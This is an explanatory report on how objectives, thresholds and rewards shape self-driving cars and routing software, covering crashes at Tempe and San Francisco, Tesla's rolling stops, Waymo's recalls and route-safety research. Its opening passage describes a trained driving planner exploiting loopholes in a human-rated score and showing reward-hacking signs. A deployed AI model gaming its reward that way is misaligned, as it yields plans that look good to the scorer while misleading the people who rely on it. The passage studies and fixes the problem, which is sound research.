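Human judgement can replace hand-written terms such as comfort and progress, but someone still has to turn the judgements into a formula. Waymo, the robotaxi company, published a dataset in which people rated up to three possible trajectories for each scene. Its Rater Feedback Score is high when a plan is close to a trajectory that the raters liked.

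*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identified two loopholes in training a planner on this score. First, the score compares positions only at three and five seconds, so a plan can swerve in between, or lurch forward and brake, as long as it is in the right place at those two moments. Second, the score uses whichever rated trajectory gives the plan its best mark, so a planner can settle on the well-rated trajectory that is easiest to copy without learning which one people preferred.

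The researchers closed the first loophole by comparing positions at every second from one to five. For the second, they replaced the best mark with a weighted sum over all the rated trajectories:

mark at one moment = Σ (weight × rating × closeness)

Closeness falls as the plan moves away from a rated trajectory. Each weight is proportional to e^(τ × rating), where τ is a constant the researchers set to 0.3 in their main version. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by steering towards one trajectory.

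Suppose raters give 9 to waiting behind a parked van and 6 to passing it, and no plan is close to both. Under Waymo's score, waiting gets 9 and passing gets 6. Under the weighted sum, waiting gets about 6.4 and passing about 1.7, so waiting now scores almost four times as high as passing, up from one and a half times.

Lu and colleagues trained on 338 driving sequences and used Waymo's original score to test on 100 others. The best result from training on the original score was 7.99, and the main version of the new reward reached 8.21. Most of the gain came from replacing the best mark with the weighted sum. Adding only the extra comparison times gave 7.97, which was no improvement.

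That doesn't show that the first loophole was harmless. The test still compared positions only at three and five seconds, so it couldn't have detected whether a plan had stopped swerving between those times.

With the loopholes closed, too much training could still lower the planner's test score. One variant used the new reward but practised only one kind of manoeuvre per scene. Its score on the training sequences kept rising, to 8.16, while its score on the test sequences fell from a peak of 7.86. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking, though a planner that had memorised the 338 training sequences would produce the same pattern.

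## Braking thresholds, driving style and fallback stops in deployed cars

Companies rarely publish the objectives used in deployed cars, but crash investigations and recall filings have revealed a few of the design choices behind them. Many of these choices are thresholds rather than weights, such as the confidence level required before the software brakes hard, or the kind of collision that makes the car pull over. Like a weight, a threshold sets a tradeoff between safety and other goals, though nobody may have calculated it.

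### How sure a car should be before it brakes

Sensors often pick up something that could be a person, a plastic bag or a shadow. Braking hard for every doubtful object gives passengers a jerky ride and may cause rear-end collisions, but a car that ignores such objects will sometimes hit a person.

Suppose a fleet encounters a million doubtful objects in a year, and ten of them are people (these numbers are illustrative). With a low braking threshold, the cars brake for all ten people and for 20,000 harmless objects. If one in 2,000 needless hard stops leads to a rear-end collision, the fleet has about ten such collisions. With a high threshold, the cars brake for only 200 harmless objects, so a rear-end collision is unlikely, but they fail to brake for two of the people.

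Let p be the probability that the object is a person in the car's path. If M is the cost of failing to brake for a person and F is the cost of braking hard for nothing, braking is better on average when

p > F / (F + M)

If hitting a person costs $5 million and a rear-end collision costs $20,000, then F, the cost of a needless stop, is $10, and the car should brake whenever p, the probability that a person is in its path, is above 2 in a million. An engineer who makes the software wait until it is 50% sure is assuming that a needless stop costs as much as hitting a person.

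A car that braked hard for every 2-in-a-million chance of danger would hardly move. It can instead slow down gently and early, while the danger is still uncertain, which adds a second or two to the trip and is less likely to surprise the driver behind.

Needless braking is a hazard. In December 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating allegations of hard braking by the robotaxis of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise eventually recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). Cruise accepted in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* that unexpected braking could increase the risk of a close-following driver hitting the car from behind.

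Uber's test cars had a similar record. In the 18 months before the fatal crash in Tempe, they were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reported these figures but not how many of the cars had braked needlessly. The rear-end crashes alone don't show this, because people also run into cars that brake for good reason.

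### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but Uber's software was driving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline reconstructed from the car's own data:

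| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the SUV's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
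| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Bicycle | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

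The software first detected her when she was about 107 metres away. From that distance, the SUV could have stopped with a steady deceleration of about 1.8 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is fairly gentle braking. The software's identification of what it was tracking was uncertain for several seconds, but that uncertainty did not trigger any slowing.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, only hard braking could help. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it did this because false alarms could have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

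After that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In this respect, the rule was like a pass-or-fail collision term in a benchmark score, which is the same whether the car hits someone at high or low speed.

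Besides the suppression, the software's limit on jerk also mattered. Such a limit makes ordinary driving more comfortable, but it delays hard braking in an emergency. Suppose the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before the recorded impact, about 22 metres away, and the brakes had responded instantly. Under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, deceleration would have built up so slowly that the SUV would still have hit Herzberg at about 56 km/h, instead of 63. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the speed to about 38 km/h. These are rough calculations from the NTSB's figures.

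### Uber's braking and Volvo's

The SUV had two systems that could have braked in an emergency. One was part of Uber's self-driving software. The other was Volvo's factory-fitted City Safety system, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, gives the best-known explanation for the lack of braking. According to Uber, its software did not make emergency braking manoeuvres "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Fortune (2018) mistakenly applied this reason to Volvo's system, City Safety. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two other reasons for switching off City Safety: the companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

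Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The SUV missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and was testing its own product, so the true benefit may have been smaller. But the NTSB concluded that switching off City Safety without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

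Uber relied on the operator to intervene when the software suppressed braking. The software did not alert her when the suppression began, and it alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

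After the crash, Uber removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and worked with Volvo to keep City Safety switched on. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. However, it was then testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h, so this is weak evidence of how often the cars would have braked needlessly at 70 km/h.

Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The newer software had better detection and prediction as well as different braking rules, so the simulation doesn't show how much the old braking rules contributed to the crash.

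### A target for smooth rides

According to leaked documents reported by Fleet Management Weekly, Uber also tracked how far its cars drove before a "bad experience", a measure that had more to do with the smoothness of the ride than with safety.

Business Insider interviewed seven current and former Uber employees, most of them unnamed, and saw internal documents. It reported that in November 2017 a member of the product team set a target of only one bad experience per ride for a year-end demonstration. Leaders of the self-driving unit also wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive with a smooth demo ride. Two days after the target was set, several engineers emailed colleagues that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. A few weeks later, they restored some of its ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

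Uber's engineers gave a safety reason for giving up emergency braking. Their email said sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and nearby drivers were not paying attention. An employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also have made the ride smoother. Uber chose the suppression deliberately, and the NTSB found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. The idea that the comfort target caused either decision is an inference, based largely on the timing.

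The engineers' argument was reasonable for software that produced many false alarms, if the operator was alert. But in September and October 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and record problems on a tablet. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress, such as miles driven without human help, had created "perverse incentives".

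### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla deliberately programmed a rolling stop into its software. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company introduced the feature in October 2020 in a test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. It let a car pass through an intersection with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without fully stopping. Hill (2022) reported that the car had to meet seven conditions before it could do this, and that Tesla's reason for adding the feature was unknown.

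Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, then decided on a recall, which disabled the feature through a software update. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been no safety issues, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

Rolling stops can be defended, but their benefit is tiny. At 9 km/h, a car can stop in about half a metre once the brakes take hold, and many human drivers roll through stop signs when nobody is coming. But if a rolling stop saves 1.5 seconds and the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the time saved is worth less than one cent. At the Department of Transportation's value of $11.6 million per death, the feature would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than one extra death in about 1.4 billion rolling stops, even without counting injuries.

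The absence of known crashes can't establish that. At an illustrative two rolling stops a day per car, all 53,822 cars would have made about 50 million over the 15 months that the feature existed. The true total was probably far lower, because Tesla first released the feature to a small group. The recall replaced a trade-off with a hard constraint to stop fully, as traffic law already required.

Incomplete stops remained a problem after Tesla removed the feature. In January 2023, NHTSA asked Tesla to file another recall because of the software's behaviour in four types of road environment, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the recall covered 362,758 vehicles, which could drive straight on from turn-only lanes, fail to stop completely or exceed speed limits. Engineers had chosen the rolling stop, but nothing in the filing's chronology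 indicates that they had chosen these behaviours. If the software had learned them from recordings of drivers, Tesla would have had no single feature to switch off.

Driving-style settings let owners make part of the same choice. An owner who picks an aggressive style saves time, while other people bear some of the added risk. As with the rolling stop, the effect on safety may be too small for any one driver to notice but large enough to matter across a fleet.

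### The case for assertive driving, and Avride's crashes

Too much caution has a cost that grows quickly. Suppose a car wants to turn onto a road where other cars pass at random, one every five seconds on average. The average wait for a gap of at least T seconds to begin is

(e^(T/5) − 1) × 5 − T

A car that accepts a six-second gap in traffic waits about six seconds on average. One that requires 12 seconds waits 38 seconds, and one that requires 20 seconds waits more than four minutes. Long before then, drivers behind it will honk or try to get around it. If six seconds is enough to turn safely, requiring 20 adds little safety for the car and may make the street more dangerous. Some assertiveness also makes a car easier to predict, because other drivers can tell it will take its turn.

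A car can also take gaps that are too small. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose self-driving cars carry passengers in Dallas through Uber's app. The opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin among an estimated 200 vehicles. Videos show the cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them, failing to slow for slow or stopped vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury. An operator was in the driver's seat in every crash.

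NHTSA wrote that the crashes "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which are different faults. If a car detects a vehicle in the next lane and moves over anyway, its objective may be at fault for requiring too small a gap. If it never detects the vehicle, its perception is at fault. Investigators would need Avride's own records to tell which happened. Crashes into stationary objects partly in the lane are ambiguous in the same way, since the car may have missed the object or accepted too little clearance.

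Avride replied that most of its cars were moving slowly and that other road users' actions had led to many of the crashes. The Autopian guessed that many were minor bumps and that Avride might be reporting every incident. Low speeds and a single alleged injury are consistent with minor bumps, but minor crashes can still reveal a setting that would be dangerous at higher speeds. The notice gives no mileage, so it can't show whether 16 crashes is a high rate. NHTSA had only reviewed the videos when it opened the case, so it suspected excessive assertiveness but had not yet established it.

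### Cruise, 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

A *fallback manoeuvre* is what a car does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over. Companies often describe its goal as a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the term refers only to a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The risk in that condition isn't necessarily as low as possible.

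Cruise designed its robotaxis to pull out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where they were after others. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. Pulling out of traffic was meant to minimise safety risks and "other disruption". Leaving the traffic lane is a sensible proxy for safety after two cars scrape each other, but after a car has run over a pedestrian, any movement can make the injuries worse.

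On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

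Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent identified three errors behind the decision to keep moving. The software failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. It recorded a side impact, which triggered a response of pulling over. According to CarExpert, a mapping error also kept the software from registering that the car was already in the outermost lane, though this was not a leading cause. Because the car was already in that lane, pulling over could do little to get it out of traffic.

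By Ng's test, the first fault was in perception. Cruise did not want its cars to pull over after running someone over, and it said a software update would have kept the robotaxi where it was. But its engineers also had to decide what the car should do when it might be wrong about a collision, and their design let it move again immediately, without waiting for a person to check.

Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting ten seconds for them would have delayed 20 other vehicles by ten seconds each, that each vehicle's time is worth $20 an hour, and that dragging someone costs $5 million. The delay would then cost about $1.10, so moving at once would be worthwhile only if the chance that a person was under the car were below about 1 in 4.5 million. The chance was far higher than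 that, because the robotaxi had just hit something that its software had intermittently classified as a pedestrian until 0.3 seconds before impact. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed the remote assistants' permission before it moved.

Earlier choices may also have contributed. As the woman walked across the robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care as they approach someone in a crosswalk, and Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi did not slow down in response. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent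 its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane.

NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The evidence from the October crash could be explained by either an objective that gave caution too little weight or a poor model of what pedestrians do when traffic blocks them.

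Cruise estimated that its post-collision software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 units covered by the recall drove 100 miles a day (an illustrative figure), the fleet would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years, so a company could test such software for months without seeing the fault.

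### The cost of staying put

Stopping in the lane can be dangerous too. Before the October crash, Cruise's cars had repeatedly obstructed emergency responders and caused congestion in San Francisco, which Koopman describes as a source of tension with the city. A car stopped in a fast lane at night can also cause a second collision while its passengers are still inside. A fallback rule that counts only the risk of the car hitting something leaves out these harms, which fall mostly on other people.

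Suppose that a fleet with a rule of always stopping in the lane blocks traffic once every 10,000 miles, and that each blockage costs other drivers $150 in lost time. Over the 10 million to 100 million miles in which Cruise expected one serious collision, the blockages would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million. That is less than the $5 million assumed for dragging someone, but the comparison leaves out emergency vehicles. If a blockage delayed one ambulance long enough for a patient to die, the total cost would be higher than that of the dragging. (Apart from Cruise's estimate, these figures are illustrative.)

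Companies can program different responses for different situations. A car that cannot interpret roadworks but has touched nothing can usually pull over, as long as it detects that the way is clear. A car that has hit something, or may have, can stay put until a remote assistant has checked around and underneath it. Since collisions are much rarer than failures to interpret a scene, this would block far fewer roads than always stopping in the lane. This approach would still depend on the car detecting the contact, on cameras that show the area beneath it, and on an assistant being available within seconds.

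## Route choice when travel time is the goal

Most routing software chooses routes by travel time. That choice determines many of a trip's risks before the car starts moving, because it sets which junctions, ramps and pedestrian crossings the car will go through.

### How the search works

The road map is a graph in which junctions are points and the stretches of road between them are links. When travel time is the goal, each link's weight is its length divided by the speed of its traffic, so a 500-metre link with traffic moving at 30 km/h has a weight of one minute.

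Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard search method, starts at the origin with a total travel time of zero. At each step, it selects the junction with the lowest total among those not yet selected. It adds the travel time of each link leading out of that junction and records the result for the junction at the other end if it is lower than any earlier total. When the algorithm selects the destination, no faster route exists, provided that no link has a negative travel time.

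Phones in moving cars report their speeds, so the software can update its travel time estimates during the trip. If a queue halves the speed on a road segment, the travel time for that segment doubles, and the next search may route around it. BGR's *How Google Maps Predicts Traffic Slowdowns Before They Happen* describes how Google Maps also revises its predicted arrival time as conditions change.

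Choosing routes only by travel time leaves out crashes, noise outside bedroom windows and danger to children walking to school. Developers can include safety without a new algorithm. *FARSA* (2019) changed the link weights in an existing routing engine, using safety scores from 1 to 5 that software had predicted from street-level photographs. The engine then returned a longer route that avoided a low-scoring road.

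### Two minutes against a crash

Suppose a driver can take 12 km of freeway in 15 minutes or 8 km of main streets in 13. Software that counts only minutes picks the streets. These distances and times are illustrative, but Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, give real crash rates for two US states, based on ten years of police reports:

| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
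| Crashes per million vehicle miles, freeways | 5.07 | 2.11 |
| Crashes per million vehicle miles, main streets | 7.03 | 8.14 |
| Crashes per million trips, freeway route | 38 | 16 |
| Crashes per million trips, street route | 35 | 40 |

In Virginia, the street route leads to about 25 more crashes per million trips than the freeway. At $20 an hour, the two minutes it saves are worth 67 cents, so the freeway is the better choice if the average crash costs more than about $27,000, which it very probably does. *Risk-Aware Navigation Framework for Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Skaug and Nojoumian, 2026) uses federal estimates, in 2016 dollars, of $11,900 for a crash without injuries, $198,500 for one with a visible but minor injury, and $11.3 million for a death. If one crash in 12 caused a minor injury and the others caused none, the average would already exceed $27,000. At an average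 of $50,000, the extra risk on the streets would cost $1.24, nearly twice what the saved time is worth.

In California, the street route is faster and, by luck, also slightly safer. Its crash rate per mile is higher, but it is 4 km shorter, so the risk of a crash over the whole trip is lower.

Averages for a road type can also mislead. Li and colleagues found that, other things equal, a Californian road segment with a ramp had about three and a half times the crash rate of one without, so a freeway route with many interchanges could have a higher crash rate than the table suggests. The rates also count minor and fatal crashes equally. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, said freeway collisions are more severe because of the higher speeds.

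### How often the fastest route is not the safest

Soheil Sohrabi and Dominique Lord compared routes between five metropolitan areas in Texas, using data on more than 29,000 road segments. According to their university, Texas A&M (2022), a route that took 8% less time could raise the risk of a crash by 23%. The trade-off varied widely between trips. From Dallas–Fort Worth to Bryan–College Station in clear weather, a route that took 8% less time raised the risk by 20%. Between Austin and Houston, a route that took 11% longer lowered the daily probability of a crash by only 1%. The study did not distinguish minor crashes from severe ones or treat the risk at intersections separately.

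Ghoul, Sayed and Fu (2023), in *Real-time safest route identification*, studied a grid of 102 intersections in Athens. Their data came from ten drones that recorded traffic over several days, according to the University of British Columbia's article *New algorithm maps safest routes for city drivers*. Crashes are too rare to show up in so little video, so the researchers looked for near-misses. They used extreme value theory, which estimates the chance of rare events from milder and more frequent ones, to estimate the crash risk on each road link. The fastest route was also the safest for 23% of trips. On average, the safest route was 22% safer than the fastest and took 11% longer.

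The safest route is worth the extra time only if the average crash costs more than about $95,000. The trip from the station to the clinic covers 4 km in about ten minutes, so 11% more time is 66 seconds, worth about 37 cents. At California's crash rate for main streets, a 22% reduction in risk prevents roughly four crashes per million trips. A route between the fastest and the safest may be better than either, and Ghoul and colleagues propose using a weighted sum of time and risk to find it.

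Skaug and Nojoumian built a system of this kind for Ohio from 3.3 million crash reports. They give each road segment a crash-rate percentile p, from 0 to 1, after weighting crashes by severity. The cost of a link becomes

ordinary cost / (1 − k × p)

where k sets how much risk matters. If k is 1, a road at the 50th percentile costs twice as much as usual, and one at the 90th costs ten times as much. On 56 commutes, the median result was 10.8% less risk for 21 more seconds of driving. The averages were 22.5% and 142 seconds, because a few commutes changed a lot, while at least a quarter showed no reduction in risk.

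A 10.8% reduction in this score doesn't mean 10.8% fewer crashes. According to the paper, each percentile compares a road only with others of its type, so a typical freeway and a typical street get similar penalties even in Virginia, where the street has nearly four times the crash rate. In Ohio, the median score was 0.56 for motorways and 0.48 for residential streets, which would nudge drivers towards the residential streets. The system also scores a route by its average risk per kilometre, so a detour along well-ranked roads lowers the score even though every extra kilometre adds some chance of a crash.

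Missing data weakens the comparison further. About 95% of the segments had no score of their own, so Skaug and Nojoumian gave them the median for their road type. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) partly remedies this by replacing the percentiles with estimated crash rates, each with a range of uncertainty. The method's developers are still connecting it to routing software.

### What navigation apps do about safety

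Google Maps uses safety as a tie-breaker. In 2021, Google announced that the app would compare the fastest routes and recommend the one with the least expected hard braking if arrival times were the same or nearly the same. If a two-minute difference is too large to qualify, the app would still recommend the street route in the Virginia example, even if that route's crash rate rose tenfold.

Hard braking is itself a proxy for crashes. Dicker (2021) explains in *A smoother ride and a more detailed Map thanks to AI* that Google detects it from the motion of phones and of cars connected to its Android Auto system. He writes that the update could eliminate over 100 million hard-braking events a year, but gives no estimate for crashes.

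Li and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, tested hard braking as a proxy for crash risk in their 2026 study. The proxy has one clear advantage, since 18 times as many road segments had hard-braking events as had recorded crashes. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes in both Virginia and California. But after the researchers adjusted for road type, ramps and lanes, doubling the rate of hard braking was associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and only about 1% more in California. These percentages assume that the study used natural logarithms, as is usual. Both results are statistically significant, but the Californian one is too small to matter much in choosing a route. The braking data also came from a single recent month, while the crash data went back ten years.

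Fortune (2023) reported that Waze, which Google also owns, added warnings about roads with a history of crashes. The alert appears shortly before the driver reaches such a road. It may make the driver more careful, but the app has already chosen the route by then.

Displaying a second objective is not the obstacle. Google's *3 new ways to navigate more sustainably with Maps* describes how the app shows the most fuel-efficient route beside the fastest, with the difference in fuel and arrival time, and lets the driver choose. Researchers give other reasons why a "safest route" button is harder to build:

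- **Data.** Safe routing depends on crash and traffic records from many local agencies, and these are often incomplete or wrong. Skaug and Nojoumian cite an audit in which police had placed almost 27% of crashes at the wrong location.
- **Liability.** The law does not yet settle who is responsible if a driver crashes on a route that an app has called safe.
- **Fairness.** Sohrabi argues that leaving the choice to drivers may be unethical, because a driver who picks the riskier route also endangers other people.

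Lack of demand is a less convincing reason. In one set of experiments that Skaug and Nojoumian cite, about 37% of respondents always picked the safest option, whatever its drawbacks. People may be less patient on an actual commute than in a survey.

Travel time also doesn't account for the danger of crime. According to Android Authority, Google Maps removed a route from Cape Town's airport that was long reputed to be dangerous, but the change seemed to cover only the most publicised hotspot and not others nearby. Blocking one route protects the drivers who would have taken it, but unless the software also weighs crime when scoring each road segment, the next-fastest route can run through another hotspot.

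### When everyone takes the fastest route

A route that is fastest for each driver can make the trip slower for all of them. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city centre. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a wide road for 45 minutes. The southern route follows another wide road for 45 minutes and then crosses a second narrow bridge. Each bridge takes one minute for every 100 cars that use it. The drivers split evenly, so each bridge takes 20 minutes and everyone arrives in 65. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

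A residential street that takes two minutes to drive connects the far end of the first bridge to the near end of the second. Once an app includes the street, the first driver to use it crosses both bridges and arrives in about 42 minutes. Others follow, and the bridges fill up. When all 4,000 drivers use the street, each bridge takes 40 minutes and the whole trip takes 82, which is 17 minutes longer than before. No driver has a reason to go back, because either old route would now take 85 minutes. This is known as Braess's paradox, after the mathematician Dietrich Braess.

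Live traffic data doesn't solve the problem. Even when the app correctly reports that both bridges are slow, the street is still on the fastest route for any one driver. The app counts only that driver's own wait at a bridge, not the delay each extra car causes for everyone behind it. It also doesn't account for the effect on the people living on the street, who now have 4,000 cars passing their homes.

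If the app hid the street, everyone would save 17 minutes, but any driver who knew about the street could still save 23 minutes by taking it. A robotaxi company has more control because it chooses the route for every car it owns. It could spread its cars out to keep its fleet moving, but it would still have little commercial reason to consider delays to other drivers or noise on the street.

Skaug and Nojoumian suggest a link cost that could include some of these effects:

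cost = α × time + β × risk × length + γ × max(0, traffic − limit)

The last term is zero until traffic on a link passes a set limit, and then it grows with every extra car. A planner could give a residential street a low limit, so that the street stays open to a few cars but is heavily penalised when hundreds arrive. Someone would have to choose γ, the weight given to disturbing the residents. The researchers have not tested this formula. Their safer routes in Ohio were only 369 metres longer on average, which they take as a sign that the system avoids large diversions through neighbourhoods. But a short cut through a neighbourhood adds no distance, so the average length can't show whether the system keeps traffic out of neighbourhoods.

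If thousands of drivers move to a road because it has few crashes, the road may become more dangerous than its old crash rate suggests. Skaug and Nojoumian propose recalculating risk and traffic in turn until neither changes much, but their current system treats risk as fixed.

### Flooded roads as exclusions

For robotaxis, safety has entered route choice mainly through exclusions. These are hard constraints, because the software removes an excluded road from the graph.

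On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), which also describes another empty Waymo that got stuck in high water there on 4 April. According to the recall notice, the car in the second incident had detected the flooded road and continued at a reduced speed (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). This could mean that the car misjudged the depth, or that its rules treated deep water as a reason to slow down but not to stop.

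Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quoted the company as identifying "an area of improvement regarding untraversable flooded lanes" on higher-speed roads. While working on a full remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reported the company's statement that it was limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur during intense rain.

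Excluding a road that may be flooded costs little compared with the harm it prevents. If, for illustration, driving into deep water with a passenger costs $1 million on average and avoiding the road adds five minutes, worth $1.67, the car should avoid the road whenever the chance of deep water is above about 2 in a million. The company can therefore afford to exclude many roads that turn out to be dry, though people who live among them may be unable to get a ride.

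An exclusion works only if the company excludes the right area before it floods. In May, two Waymo vehicles stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that the company then suspended service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. Waymo made this temporary change because excluding selected roads had not been enough.

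### California's freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into closed ramps and construction zones on freeways in the San Francisco and Phoenix areas. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled almost 4,000 vehicles in June because the software did not reliably recognise such closures. Waymo resumed freeway service in July.

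On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

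California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

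Banning every freeway, rather than only the sections under construction, avoids relying on the cars or a map to identify those sections. The cars had failed to recognise them even after a recall meant to fix the problem, and a map can exclude a closure only if someone reports it in time.

The ban also moves trips onto other roads. Engadget expects it to change the routes, length and cost of rides (*Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). Koopman said that cars can still reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, "but it's not a lot of fun", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He welcomed the ban anyway.

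Its net effect on safety is hard to estimate. In Li and colleagues' data, Californian main streets had 39% more crashes per mile than freeways, which suggests that moving trips to the streets could increase collisions. But those figures describe ordinary traffic and are weak evidence of the risk from a robotaxi that drives towards a road crew at freeway speed. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but most of the miles behind that claim were probably on surface streets, since it had offered public freeway rides for less than a year in total. Its record is therefore more reassuring about the roads it still uses than about freeways.

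The software will still look for the fastest route among the roads that remain, so it will favour a residential street beside a freeway if that street saves a minute over the main road. A regulator who counted only freeway incidents would miss any harm on that street.

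## Dispatch: matching vehicles to riders

Dispatch software assigns a car to each rider before routing software picks a route. Ride-hailing platforms make tens of millions of these matches a day, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). When a human is driving, each match also determines which two strangers will be alone together in a car.

### Matching in batches

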